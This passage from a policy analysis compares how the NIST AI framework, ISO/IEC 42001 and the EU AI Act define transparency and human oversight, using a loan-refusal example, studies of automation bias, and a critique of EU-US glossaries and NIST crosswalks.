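- **Article 13:** The card fails, because it omits the company's contact details, the human oversight measures and the upkeep that the system needs. The company could fix this by adding the missing items and supplying the card with the system.
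- **Article 50:** The card is beside the point. If the bank takes applications through a chatbot, applicants need a notice when the conversation starts.
- **Article 86:** The card fails, since an average accuracy of 91% doesn't explain the score's role in one person's refusal.

Conversely, a letter could satisfy Article 86 and contain almost nothing that Article 13 requires. For example, the bank might tell an applicant that an AI score contributed to the refusal, mainly because the declared income didn't match the bank statements on file.

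Real model cards often omit more than this invented one. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compared a sample of cards with published ethics guidelines and found that almost all documented intended uses. Fewer discussed limitations, and none included information on explainability. Many did explain how to interact with the model correctly, often through code examples, so the intended "user" was a programmer.

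A citizen may not find an AI system's model card. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) examined a German proposal and the two most developed European standards for algorithm registers, which are public lists of the AI systems that governments use. None of the three has a field for attaching or linking to a model card.

### Transparency read as documentation

Organisations have reason to treat transparency as paperwork, because auditors can count documents more easily than they can judge whether anyone understood them. The Playbook that accompanies NIST's framework encourages this. It has a heading, "Transparency and Documentation", under which it lists questions for organisations to record. *The SMART+ Framework* summarises transparency in ISO/IEC 42001 as structured documentation, model cards and explainability records.

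Under that reading, auditors and regulators keep most of the information they need, and deployers keep a good deal. It leaves out the person affected, particularly someone who doesn't know that a system is involved. That person may be the only one able to spot certain errors. In the refusal letter example, the applicant might see at once that the bank statements belonged to somebody else with the same name, while an auditor could read every file on the model without discovering the mistake. If the system were choosing patients for urgent treatment, such a mistake could be fatal, and a rule requiring that patients be told of the system's role would be safety-critical.

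*SCITUS* (2026), an adaptation of the NIST framework for Canada, leaves affected people out of its definition of "accountable and transparent" but covers them in its requirements. Its "NIST definition" refers to a clear assignment of responsibility and to openness about a system's operations, capabilities and limitations. That isn't NIST's wording, and it omits people who are unaware that they are interacting with AI. The requirements that follow include public notices before deployment, explanations for affected individuals and, at the two highest impact levels, a human review with the power to overturn the decision. These requirements are firmer on notice and redress than NIST's original, but a company that copied only the definition into its own policy would include none of them.

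### The case for several meanings

These differences need not be mistakes. The applicant and the regulator have different questions, and giving both the same document would serve one of them badly. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) formalizes this by defining transparency as a relation between a system and the legitimate questions that people in a particular role have about it. A system can then be transparent to the bank and opaque to the applicant. The paper argues that treating transparency as a property of the system alone leads to token disclosures that serve no particular purpose.

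*So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), a study of early adopters who build systems from several language models working together, groups participants' accounts of transparency into three kinds: for developers, for users and for governance. In the NIST text and the ISO taxonomy, the information people receive is also meant to depend on their role. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes disclosures to the public from those that the AI Act directs to governments and downstream firms.

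This defence is persuasive for a framework as a whole, but weaker for adaptations of it. Article 13 of the AI Act can be narrow because Articles 50 and 86 cover other people. A hospital or bank that borrows only Article 13, under the heading "transparency", leaves those people out unless the law applies to it anyway. Comparisons that rate whole jurisdictions can obscure such differences in who is covered. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) compares the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and China by their main transparency mechanisms, the extent of explainability and the effect on trust. This can show which system demands more, but not necessarily who receives the information.

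An organisation can guard against the problem by stating who must receive the information in every clause about transparency. A bank, for example, would replace "the system shall be transparent" with "the bank shall tell each applicant that it uses an AI score and explain the score's role in any refusal". A reviewer could then see whether a clause for applicants was missing.

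## Human oversight in the NIST, ISO and EU texts

"Human oversight" can mean that a person is able to change what an AI system does, or only that an organisation has put someone in charge of watching it. For example, a bank may have a head of AI oversight who reads a monthly report, but no loan officer who can reverse a wrong refusal. Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that AI policy often fails to distinguish these meanings. They use "control" for measures that prevent failures before or during a system's operation, and "oversight" for later review and for governance. They add that oversight meant to prevent harm also needs control, because an alarm is of little use if the person it alerts cannot intervene. In their terms, the AI Act's article on human oversight is mostly about control, while the NIST and ISO passages that use the phrase are mostly about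 governance.

### From the 2019 guidelines to Article 14

The EU expert group's 2019 guidelines describe three forms of human oversight. With a human in the loop, someone can intervene in every decision, though the group thought this neither possible nor desirable in many cases. With a human on the loop, someone can intervene during design and monitor the system while it runs. With a human in command, someone can oversee the system's overall activity, including its effects on society, and decide whether and when to use it.

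Later accounts have changed these forms of oversight. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), which cites the EU's 2019 text, assigns them by risk, with a human in the loop for high- and medium-risk systems and a human on the loop for low-risk ones. That could mislead a carmaker, because automatic emergency braking is plainly high-risk, yet nobody could approve each use of the brakes in time.

EU lawmakers dropped the three labels when they wrote the AI Act but kept the emphasis on ability. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official web page with the text as of July 2026, shows no amendments to the article. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. The system must enable the overseer to:

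- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

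The power to override appears to come from the guidelines' human-in-command approach, which also covered the decision not to use a system "in a particular situation". A provider only has to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, so a warning in the manual might be enough, whether or not its readers then resist the bias.

Two phrases are open to interpretation. The overseer needs these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the provider builds oversight measures into the system "when technically feasible". Otherwise the provider can specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second employee check every refusal.

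The article is strictest about remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that picks a face out of a crowd. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In those settings a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception could remove the check where a mistake would do most harm.

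Article 14 governs how the provider designs the system, and Article 26 covers the people who use it. Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a practitioner's guide, summarises the deployer's duty as designating people with competence, training and authority. The duties depend on each other, because staff can use a stop button effectively only if the provider has built one and they know when to press it.

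### Roles, processes and deactivation in NIST's framework

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) breaks each of the framework's four functions into numbered outcomes, two of which deal with oversight directly. GOVERN 3.2 calls for policies that "define and differentiate roles and responsibilities" for oversight and for the ways people and AI work together. MAP 3.5 calls on organisations to define, assess and document their "processes for human oversight". Neither outcome specifies what the overseer must be able to do, so an organisation could achieve both through documentation alone.

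NIST covers the power to intervene under headings other than oversight. The section on safety discusses shutdown, and the section on validity notes that risk management may need to include human intervention where a system cannot detect or correct its own errors. MANAGE 2.4, the firmest of these passages, calls for working mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems, and for people who understand that this is their responsibility. Someone adapting the framework who searched it for "oversight" would find the passages on roles and documents but miss those on shutting a system down.

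MANAGE 2.4 also applies more narrowly than Article 14. It covers systems whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use", whereas the Act lets the overseer override an output in any situation. A credit model may work as its makers intended and still be wrong about an applicant whose income fell during parental leave. NIST addresses that case in MEASURE 3.3, which calls for processes through which users and affected communities can report problems and appeal outcomes, and in MANAGE 4.1, which lists "appeal and override" among the things a monitoring plan should cover.

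NIST placed GOVERN 3.2, the outcome on oversight roles, in a category about workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. An editor who deleted that category for unrelated reasons would also delete GOVERN 3.2.

### ISO/IEC 42001 has no control on human oversight

The practitioner site RiskProfs lists the 38 controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001, and none has human oversight in its title. The subject comes up in Annex B, which gives guidance on implementing the controls. For example, Annex B suggests human reviewers with the authority to override a system's decisions, as part of its guidance on a broader control under which the organisation sets objectives for responsible use.

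A table in which NIST maps its framework to the final draft of the standard supports the same conclusion. It pairs MAP 3.5 with guidance on processes for responsible design, technical documentation and information for users. All of these items could help an overseer, but their titles refer to processes and information, not a power to intervene. The row for GOVERN 3.2 labels item B.3.2 "Management review inputs", apparently by mistake, since elsewhere the table calls it "AI roles and responsibilities". That item is the most relevant to appointing an overseer.

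Organisations choose which of the standard's listed controls apply to them and justify the ones they leave out, but they don't have to justify leaving out a control that isn't on the list. An organisation can therefore obtain a certificate without giving anyone the power to override its AI systems, unless its own risk assessment shows that someone needs that power. A careful organisation can add its own oversight control, which an auditor can then check.

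Summaries can hide this gap. The software vendor SureCloud describes the Annex A controls as covering "governance, data, model lifecycle, human oversight, and operational monitoring". This list of themes is defensible, but a customer could think it means every certified company has someone who can intervene.

### Controllability and the standards in preparation

ISO covers the power to intervene in a separate ISO/IEC technical specification, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which describes controllability as a "technical prerequisite of human oversight". A system is controllable if it can show its current state to a controller, and can accept and carry out the controller's instructions. But the controller may be an "authorized human or another external agent", so a trading system that only another program could halt would be controllable in this sense.

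The specification also records that ISO documents use "control" in different ways. In ISO/IEC 23894, the standard on AI risk management, it means an organisation's ability to influence or restrict activities that create risk. A report that "controls are in place" under that standard may therefore not show whether anyone can stop the AI system.

ISO/IEC is preparing a standard on oversight itself. *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) extends the controllability specification and restores the explicit reference to humans, defining oversight as "human control and monitoring of AI systems". In November 2025 the draft reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment and vote. The standard will offer only guidance, so an organisation could follow it loosely without breaching a requirement.

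The European draft standard prEN 18229-3 stays closer to Article 14. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the edition from Germany's standards institute, DIN, has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs, and on bringing a system to a safe state. It also has a clause on testing for automation bias, whereas the Act requires only awareness of it. The draft sorts oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. The choice matters because retrospective review can let a bank correct a wrongful refusal the next morning, but it can't undo an overdose in a hospital.

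Human oversight only recently gained its own part of the European standard. In March 2026, the Serbian standards institute's entry for the same part, *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2026), still combined human oversight with transparency. The German public could comment on the draft until October 2026, and its wording may change. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published its own guideline on human oversight for use until the harmonised standards are ready.

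### The five elements compared

| Element | NIST | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Nobody named in the outcomes on oversight | Nobody named, as there is no such control | People whose health, safety or fundamental rights are at risk |
| Who must act | The organisation | The organisation | The provider designs the system; the deployer assigns the overseers |
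| Under what conditions | Deactivation applies when results are inconsistent with intended use | Where the organisation's own risk assessment calls for oversight | Intended use and foreseeable misuse, with override "in any particular situation" |
| What must be done or be possible | Roles and processes exist; someone can deactivate the system | Nothing specific; the guidance suggests a power to override | Overseers can understand, interpret, override and stop the system |
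| How it is shown | Documentation | Documentation and audit | Conformity assessment, with no set test of how overseers perform |

### One loan system under several texts

Suppose a bank buys a system that refuses loans automatically. The bank's policy names the head of credit risk as "human oversight lead", sets out her duties and requires a monthly review of refusal rates. If the rates look wrong, she can have the system switched off. Loan officers see every refusal, but the software gives them no way to change one.

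The policy satisfies the wording of GOVERN 3.2 and MAP 3.5, and the power to switch the system off probably satisfies MANAGE 2.4. The bank falls short on MEASURE 3.3 and MANAGE 4.1, because its policy provides for neither appeals nor overrides. It could obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate if its risk assessment supported the arrangement. The system would also be controllable in ISO's sense.

A lending system would fail Article 14 of the EU AI Act if nobody could reverse its individual refusals. If it turned down an applicant who had been on parental leave, for example, the loan officer might see the mistake at once but be unable to correct it. A case study of credit lending by the research institute HIIG concluded that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases like this one.

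A policy that replaced Article 14 with MAP 3.5 would lose part of the meaning of human oversight, since this system satisfies MAP 3.5 but fails Article 14. For a loan, the loss would cause an injustice that the bank could later correct. If the same design sorted emergency patients, a nurse's inability to move a patient out of the routine queue would be safety-critical.

Now suppose the vendor adds a "reverse" button, but the bank gives officers ninety seconds for each file and counts every reversal against their performance targets. The design looks much better under Article 14, but it is doubtful that the officers have the authority Article 26 requires, and they may also miss the mistake.

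### Do overseers catch errors?

In 2022 Ben Green published a survey of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green found that the evidence suggests they cannot. He also argued that the policies can do harm by giving agencies a false sense of security about flawed tools. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their planned oversight will work before they adopt an algorithm.

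An experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues supports his doubts. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system designed to be fair, others from a generic one that discriminated. Participants were equally likely to follow either system's advice. Their oversight did not prevent the generic system's discrimination. The fair system reduced bias by gender but not by nationality. The European Commission (2025), whose research centre ran the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

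Studies in medicine show more clearly how large the effect can be. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

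| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of these cases wrong. The figures don't predict error rates in a clinic, because the product was fictitious and a hospital would probably not keep one that erred in 30% of cases. They still show that competence, which Article 26 requires, offers only partial protection.

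Good advice also has large benefits, which makes the problem harder. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times more likely in a simulated study of 223 health professionals. The figure must refer to odds, unless fewer than a tenth of the unaided decisions were right. Wrong advice made the professionals less accurate than they were without help. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions similarly helped less experienced physicians considerably, but biased outputs removed much of the gain. An organisation that told its staff to distrust the system would avoid some errors but also lose some of the benefit of good advice.

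*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also cites evidence that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report that participants in their experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. These findings are a problem for Article 14, which relies partly on interpretation tools.

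*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports more encouraging results. In its randomised trial, general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical language model, and reported clinically significant hallucinations (details the model had made up) in 6.5% of its responses. They caught most of them, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall with AMIE's help than without it. The 6.5% figure depends on what the cardiologists noticed, and they often described the hallucinations as mild.

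These findings may be compatible. Automation bias grows as outputs become harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A cardiologist can check an invented scan finding against the scan report, but a radiologist who doubts a suggested cancer category can only re-examine the same ambiguous image. If this explains the findings, the loan officer would do better with a system that displayed "income fell in March" than one that displayed a score of 412.

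Overseers can also intervene too much. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, includes a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing a risk score. In a trial of one risk tool, judges followed its recommendations 70% of the time, but in other studies judges often overrode such tools. Some judges did better than the algorithm. Elsewhere, longer sentences for Black defendants suggested that departures from the recommendations reflected bias. The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of oversight quality unless someone also checks which overrides were right.

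Most of this evidence comes from artificial settings. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that research on the subject consists largely of conceptual work and controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, with little about what overseers do in their jobs. Experiments can also end before behaviour changes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits.

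### Documented roles as a precondition

A good argument for NIST's approach is that an organisation must decide who oversees a system before it can train that person, give them time, or protect them when they overrule a machine that their manager paid for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second. A stop button is not enough, because overseers also need to know that they may override the system and to have the authority to do so without damaging their careers. They need training that includes cases where the system is known to be wrong, and information about its confidence and limits when they make each decision.

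Oversight documents can record what overseers have the power to do as well as who they are. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a hiring system whose transcription software makes more errors with some applicants than with others. Its oversight plan assigns a reviewer who can ignore the AI's evaluation and judge the applicant independently. Other staff watch for patterns across applicants and can stop the evaluation software. An organisation that wrote its MAP 3.5 documents this way would come close to what Article 14 requires.

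The defence holds for organisations that use the role description to settle what the overseer can do. It doesn't cover the bank in the example, whose policy described the head of credit risk's duties in full but left the loan officers powerless. A well-written role description also doesn't show that the person in the role will notice errors. The bank could test this by adding a few deliberately wrong refusals to the officers' files each month and counting how many they reverse.

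## What official glossaries and crosswalks record and leave out

When two governments or standards bodies use the same word differently, they can agree on a common definition in a glossary or set their provisions side by side in a crosswalk. Either can spare readers from comparing hundreds of pages, but people may treat it as a replacement for the original texts. This does more harm when the glossary or crosswalk records only similarities and leaves out differences.

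### The EU-US glossary

The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council (2022), a forum where the EU and the United States coordinate policy, planned a shared AI vocabulary in a December 2022 roadmap. It expected common terms to make it easier to develop standards and identify responsibilities. In 2023 it presented the first edition of its *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*.

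The glossary covers terms that experts considered essential to a risk-based approach to AI and useful for transatlantic cooperation. For each term, the experts looked for existing EU and US definitions, then picked one, combined the two or wrote their own. The first edition has 65 terms, with columns for the EU, US and final definitions. Readers can compare the columns to see what each side gave up, except where cells are blank.

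The experts marked another 41 terms as "pending" because lawmakers or other institutions were still settling them. These include "risk", "harm", "provider" and "user", so the two sides had no agreed words for who must protect whom, or from what. The experts said they were not aiming for complete harmonisation.

| Term | EU definition | US definition | Final definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Technical robustness suited to the context, plus robustness "from a social perspective", so that no unintentional harm occurs | Maintaining performance under a variety of circumstances | The EU definition, with the US one inserted to explain technical robustness |
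| Reliability | Behaving as expected, even for inputs not seen in training or testing | Closeness of first estimates to later ones | The EU definition |
| Opacity | Lack of transparency about how a system reaches a result | Processes, functions, output or behaviour are unavailable or incomprehensible to all stakeholders | The US definition |

The final definition of robustness includes both performance and harm, but it mentions harm only as a reason why robustness matters and doesn't require a system to do anything in particular. A company could quote the glossary's words about harm and still sell a delivery robot that keeps driving over ice. NIST's own condition, that a system in an unexpected setting should act to minimise harm to people, would have been firmer. The US column includes only the sentence that NIST borrowed from ISO/IEC, even though the experts cite NIST's framework for other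 terms.

The experts had good reason to reject the US column's definition of reliability, which comes from the OECD and concerns statistics. By that definition, an office's first estimate of 2.1% economic growth is reliable if the office later revises it to 2.0%. However, NIST already had a definition suited to engineering: the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions.

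The glossary's definition of reliability is broader than NIST's in one respect, since it covers new kinds of input, which NIST treats under robustness. It is also vaguer, because it omits how long the system must keep working. A hospital might buy a patient monitor that ran for 10,000 hours without failing under its rated conditions. That record would support calling the monitor reliable in NIST's sense, but it wouldn't show how the monitor behaves with a kind of patient its makers never tested it on.

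Neither transparency nor human oversight is on the list of defined terms or the pending list, and the experts don't explain why. The nearest entry to transparency is opacity, which they call "usually an antonym for transparency". The phrase "all stakeholders" in the definition of opacity makes it a poor substitute. Suppose a credit-scoring company's engineers understand its model, but the bank and the applicants don't. Under a literal reading of the definition, the system isn't opaque, because some stakeholders understand it, and someone relying on the antonym could call it transparent. The rejected EU definition included a sentence about how opacity makes it hard to identify and prove breaches of the law, including of fundamental rights. Without that sentence, the entry no longer explains why opacity matters to applicants.

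### What the second edition changed

The second edition of the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, presented in 2024, amended 24 terms and added 13. It came after a four-week comment period in late 2023 that drew 34 contributions. The entries for robustness and reliability did not change, and the second edition, like the first, had no entry for transparency or human oversight.

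The definition of opacity has improved now that a system can count as opaque because of a single feature, such as the provenance of its data. But that feature must still be unavailable or incomprehensible to "all stakeholders", so the credit-scoring system could still not count as opaque.

The new definition of autonomy covers human oversight indirectly, by sorting systems into human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop. The experts relate these labels to the level of "meaningful involvement of human beings" but don't define them further. The EU's 2019 guidelines had a different third category, human-in-command, which included the decision whether to use a system at all. A company could classify its system under the new definition without establishing whether anyone can stop it.

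Four of the new entries, including "AI system" and "training data", cover topics on or close to the pending list. "Provider", "user", "risk" and "harm" still have no definition. The experts also took the lack of comments on 24 of the original terms as evidence of an emerging consensus, but this is weak evidence because few people responded and they had little time.

### The Japanese crosswalks

Japan's AI Safety Institute and NIST compared NIST's framework with Japan's AI Guidelines for Business in two 2024 crosswalks. NIST's *Crosswalk 1* sets out the definitions.

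| Term | NIST column | Japanese column |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Maintain performance under a variety of circumstances | Maintain performance under a variety of conditions and avoid significantly incorrect decisions about unrelated events |
| Transparency | Information is available to individuals interacting with the system, aware of it or not | Businesses provide appropriate information to stakeholders within a reasonable scope, and ensure that systems are verifiable where necessary and technically possible |
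| Human oversight | No row | No row |

On robustness, both frameworks go beyond the sentence NIST borrows from ISO/IEC. NIST adds a condition about protecting people from harm, while Japan rules out certain bad decisions. The Japanese text could require, for example, that a model for chest X-rays avoid diagnosing a collapsed lung when someone uploads a picture of a hand. But the NIST column again contains only the ISO/IEC sentence, without the condition about harm, so a reader would conclude that Japan asks for more than NIST.

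The Japanese text puts the duty of transparency on businesses, which makes it clearer than NIST's definition about who must act. But NIST's definition includes people who don't know they are dealing with AI, so it is clearer about who should benefit. Under the Japanese wording, a business could decide that informing those people falls outside a "reasonable scope".

NIST's *Crosswalk 2* compares concepts instead of definitions. It covers 39 topics and marks 33 of them "No differences noted". One of these is accountability and transparency, despite the contrast in the first crosswalk. Another is "secure and resilient", although the first crosswalk records no clear mention of resilience in the Japanese guidelines. According to a footnote, the phrase means that no major conceptual differences were identified, which "does not imply that no differences are present". People who copy the comment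 into a slide or a compliance tool will probably omit the footnote.

The crosswalk also records "No differences noted" for human oversight. On the NIST side, that row covers the outcomes on oversight roles, documentation and processes. MANAGE 2.4, which calls for mechanisms to deactivate a system that isn't working as intended, appears elsewhere, including under "Decommission", so a company that checked only the oversight row would miss the difference recorded there. NIST emphasises mechanisms and responsibilities for taking systems out of service safely, while Japan focuses on what to tell stakeholders afterwards.

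### NIST's crosswalks to ISO/IEC standards

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists crosswalks that NIST and outside organisations have produced. To be included, a crosswalk must accurately reflect NIST's framework, but there is no equivalent condition for the text it is compared with. NIST adds that a listing doesn't endorse the other text or imply that either text fully covers the other.

Three of the crosswalks concern ISO/IEC standards on managing AI. Microsoft supplied the first, and INCITS/AI, a US standards committee, supplied the other two.

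| Standard | Version compared | Level of comparison | Gaps recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42001, management systems | Final draft | NIST's 72 outcomes | None |
| 42005, impact assessment | Earlier-stage draft | NIST's 19 categories | Eight NIST categories without a match |
| 23894, risk management (revised crosswalk) | Published standard | NIST's four functions | One ISO/IEC clause without a match |

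The crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 is the most detailed and the easiest to misread. NIST's table gives at least one match for every outcome and doesn't list any ISO/IEC clauses left unmatched, which makes the coverage look complete. It matches MANAGE 2.4 to intended use, information for users, technical documentation and processes for responsible design. The titles of these four suggest that an organisation could address them all by writing documents, without building anything that switches the system off. The table matches the outcome that a system can "fail safely" to event logs, monitoring, risk assessment, and verification and validation. Event logs can only record that a system failed, though verification and validation could include a test of safe failure.

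Similarly, the row on transparency risks omits "Information for interested parties", the item whose title fits the subject best, though three other rows include it. A reader who looked up only "transparency" would miss it. Because the crosswalk uses a final draft of the standard, users should also check each clause against the published version, which ISO sells.

NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology* shows gaps more clearly, with a dash beside eight categories, including all four under Manage. These gaps make sense because an impact assessment identifies possible harms and leaves the response to other processes. The dashes let an organisation see at once that it will need those processes too.

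The dashes are less informative about oversight. One is beside GOVERN 3, the category on workforce diversity that also contains NIST's outcome on oversight roles. The mappers matched the draft standard's clause on allocating responsibilities to two other categories. They may have decided the clause had no bearing on oversight roles, or they may have read only the category's heading.

The revised crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894 is the least detailed, since it matches clauses only to NIST's four functions. NIST lists clause 6.2, on communication and consultation, as unmapped. That judgement is open to challenge, because NIST has a category on engaging with the people and organisations involved in AI, but the explicit note at least lets critics see the judgement and dispute it.

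### Saying how two provisions are related

*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), NIST guidance written for cybersecurity and privacy, notes that many crosswalks pair two provisions without stating how they are related. One provision might be a prerequisite for the other, be part of it, or only overlap with it. An unexplained pairing saves people "a little time", but they still have to read both documents. The guidance describes a better method, in which mappers state the relationship, the purpose of the mapping and their assumptions, so that users don't have to guess.

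One of the styles they describe borrows its labels from set theory. A mapper treats each provision as a set of content and chooses one of five relationships:

- **Equal:** the two provisions have the same content.
- **Subset of:** the second provision contains everything in the first, and more.
- **Superset of:** the first provision contains everything in the second, and more.
- **Intersects with:** they share some content, and each has something that the other lacks.
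- **No relationship:** they share nothing.

The mapper also records whether the label is based on comparing the provisions' wording (syntactic), their meaning (semantic) or the results of carrying them out (functional). For example, "a nurse can stop the pump" and "a nurse can halt the pump" differ in wording but not in meaning. "The pump has a working stop button within the nurse's reach" differs from both in meaning but should produce much the same result.

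NIST accepts mappings of this kind in its online catalogue for cybersecurity and related fields. None of the AI crosswalks described above uses the labels, not even the two that INCITS/AI supplied eighteen months after the guidance came out.

The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2025) does use them. It maps NIST's AI framework to a catalogue of security and privacy controls and scores the strength of each relationship out of ten. One row covers MAP 2.2, which calls for documenting a system's knowledge limits and how its output may be "utilized and overseen by humans". The mappers label it equal, on functional grounds, to a control on documenting knowledge limits and give the relationship a strength of ten.

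The control doesn't mention human oversight. A bank could satisfy it by documenting that its credit model is unreliable for applicants under 25, without recording how anyone should check the model's output. "Superset of" would have been a better label for MAP 2.2, because the bank could have seen from it that the control covers only part of MAP 2.2. Knowing a model's limits does help people oversee it, but that doesn't make the control equal to MAP 2.2.

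Another row shows how a small change of wording can alter a requirement. GOVERN 3.2 calls for defined roles in "human-AI configurations", meaning the ways people and AI work together. The corresponding control refers to configurations of AI and autonomous technologies, which an IT department could take to mean software settings. The mappers did signal a difference here by choosing "intersects with" and a strength of five. Such labels make a mapper's judgement easier to check, but the judgement can still be wrong, and two mappers may label the same pair differently.

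### Why chains of mappings fail

Organisations often want to compare two texts that nobody has mapped directly. Joining a crosswalk between texts A and B to one between texts B and C can produce a wrong mapping from A to C, even when both crosswalks are accurate.

Suppose B has ten elements, and A and C each share six of them. The three texts then have between two and six elements in common, depending on which ones A and C share with B. If B has twelve elements, A might share elements 1 to 6 and C elements 7 to 12. No element would then be common to all three, although both crosswalks would correctly record a substantial overlap with B.

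Some relationships hold across a chain of mappings. If A is a subset of B, and B is a subset of C, then A is a subset of C. "Equal" also holds, provided every label is exact. A label such as the one for MAP 2.2, which treats two provisions as equal although one omits oversight, can make every later step wrong. But if both links are labelled "intersects with", the two ends of the chain may have nothing in common. The number of shared elements is also no guide to their importance, since the two that survive might concern record-keeping while the power to stop the system is lost.

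Published mappings can produce such a chain for human oversight. Dhiman pairs Article 14 of the AI Act with NIST's Govern function and "human-AI configuration", a phrase that points to GOVERN 3.2. The Secure Controls Framework links GOVERN 3.2 to four controls. It gives the control on oversight roles a strength of five and gives eight to the other three, which cover publishing security documentation, operations security and standard operating procedures. A reader who followed the higher scores could get from a legal requirement that people be able to override an AI system to a control on publishing a company's cybersecurity policies.

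### Dhiman's objection and remedy

Dhiman argues that crosswalk tables, by pairing clauses, functions and articles, make the three anchor texts look largely interchangeable and so hide three differences between them. He argues that better matching of controls cannot solve this problem.

The first is legal status. Dhiman calls it a "category error" to treat an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof that a product complies with the AI Act.

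The texts also differ in what they govern. A bank could have an excellent organisation-wide data quality policy and still train one credit model on poor data. The policy might satisfy the standard, but Article 10 of the Act sets requirements for that particular system's data. Meeting one legal duty may therefore take several controls, any of which may need several kinds of evidence.

Finally, the texts treat risk differently. The AI Act classifies credit scoring as high-risk because it appears on a list of uses. Under NIST's framework, the bank measures risk in context and might find little risk left after adding safeguards. Dhiman would record both results, along with the bank's own assessment under the ISO/IEC standard, so that the bank doesn't take a low measured risk to mean that its legal duties no longer apply.

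His remedy is a taxonomy with a "traceability spine". Each control in an organisation's shared list links back to the ISO/IEC clause, the NIST outcome, the article of the Act and the principle behind it, and forward to evidence. For example, a principle against discrimination might link to a fairness policy, then to a method of measuring bias, the data requirements in Article 10 and finally a completed bias test. If someone proposed deleting the test, a reviewer could see which requirements depended on it.

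Dhiman's row on human oversight shows why the links need to be specific. For ISO/IEC 42001, he cites "Annex A oversight controls", though no control there mentions human oversight in its title. Elsewhere he places human oversight in the standard's leadership clauses. If he had named a specific control or clause, as his own rule requires, readers could have checked whether it gives anyone the power to override a system.

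His example of a system that sorts medical images has a related weakness. He treats Article 14 as satisfied because the radiologist remains the decision-maker, but the article also requires that the radiologist be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stop it. A radiologist with the final say but no information about the system's errors would have only part of what the article requires.

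Dhiman's single-author paper is a conceptual study based on a selection of documents, and he acknowledges that he has not tested the taxonomy in field studies or experiments. These limits matter mainly for his claim that the taxonomy would reduce work, since nobody has measured how much time organisations would save or how many gaps they would find. Anyone can check his point about legal status against the texts.

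### The case for crosswalks

Crosswalks help organisations whose teams follow different frameworks. According to Dhiman, security teams often pursue ISO/IEC 42001, risk and engineering teams adopt NIST's framework, and lawyers interpret the AI Act, all separately. An organisation can end up with several lists of its AI systems and several oversight procedures that contradict one another. With a good crosswalk, a bank could test its credit model for bias once, use the results for its certificate, internal risk review and legal file, and put the staff time saved into better tests.

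A crosswalk can also reveal a gap that is hard to notice in either text alone. An organisation can see from the dashes for ISO/IEC 42005 that an impact assessment won't cover how the organisation responds to harm. Readers of the EU-US glossary can find the definitions that the experts rejected in its columns. Readers who doubt a pairing can check the original texts, which a rewritten policy may not cite.

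These advantages depend on mappers recording what doesn't match. In a row on human oversight, for example, a mapper could label Article 14 and MAP 3.5 "intersects with", on functional grounds, and note that both call for human oversight, but only Article 14 requires the power to override an output and only MAP 3.5 calls for the organisation to assess its oversight processes. A bank that read this row would know to check whether its loan officers can reverse a refusal.

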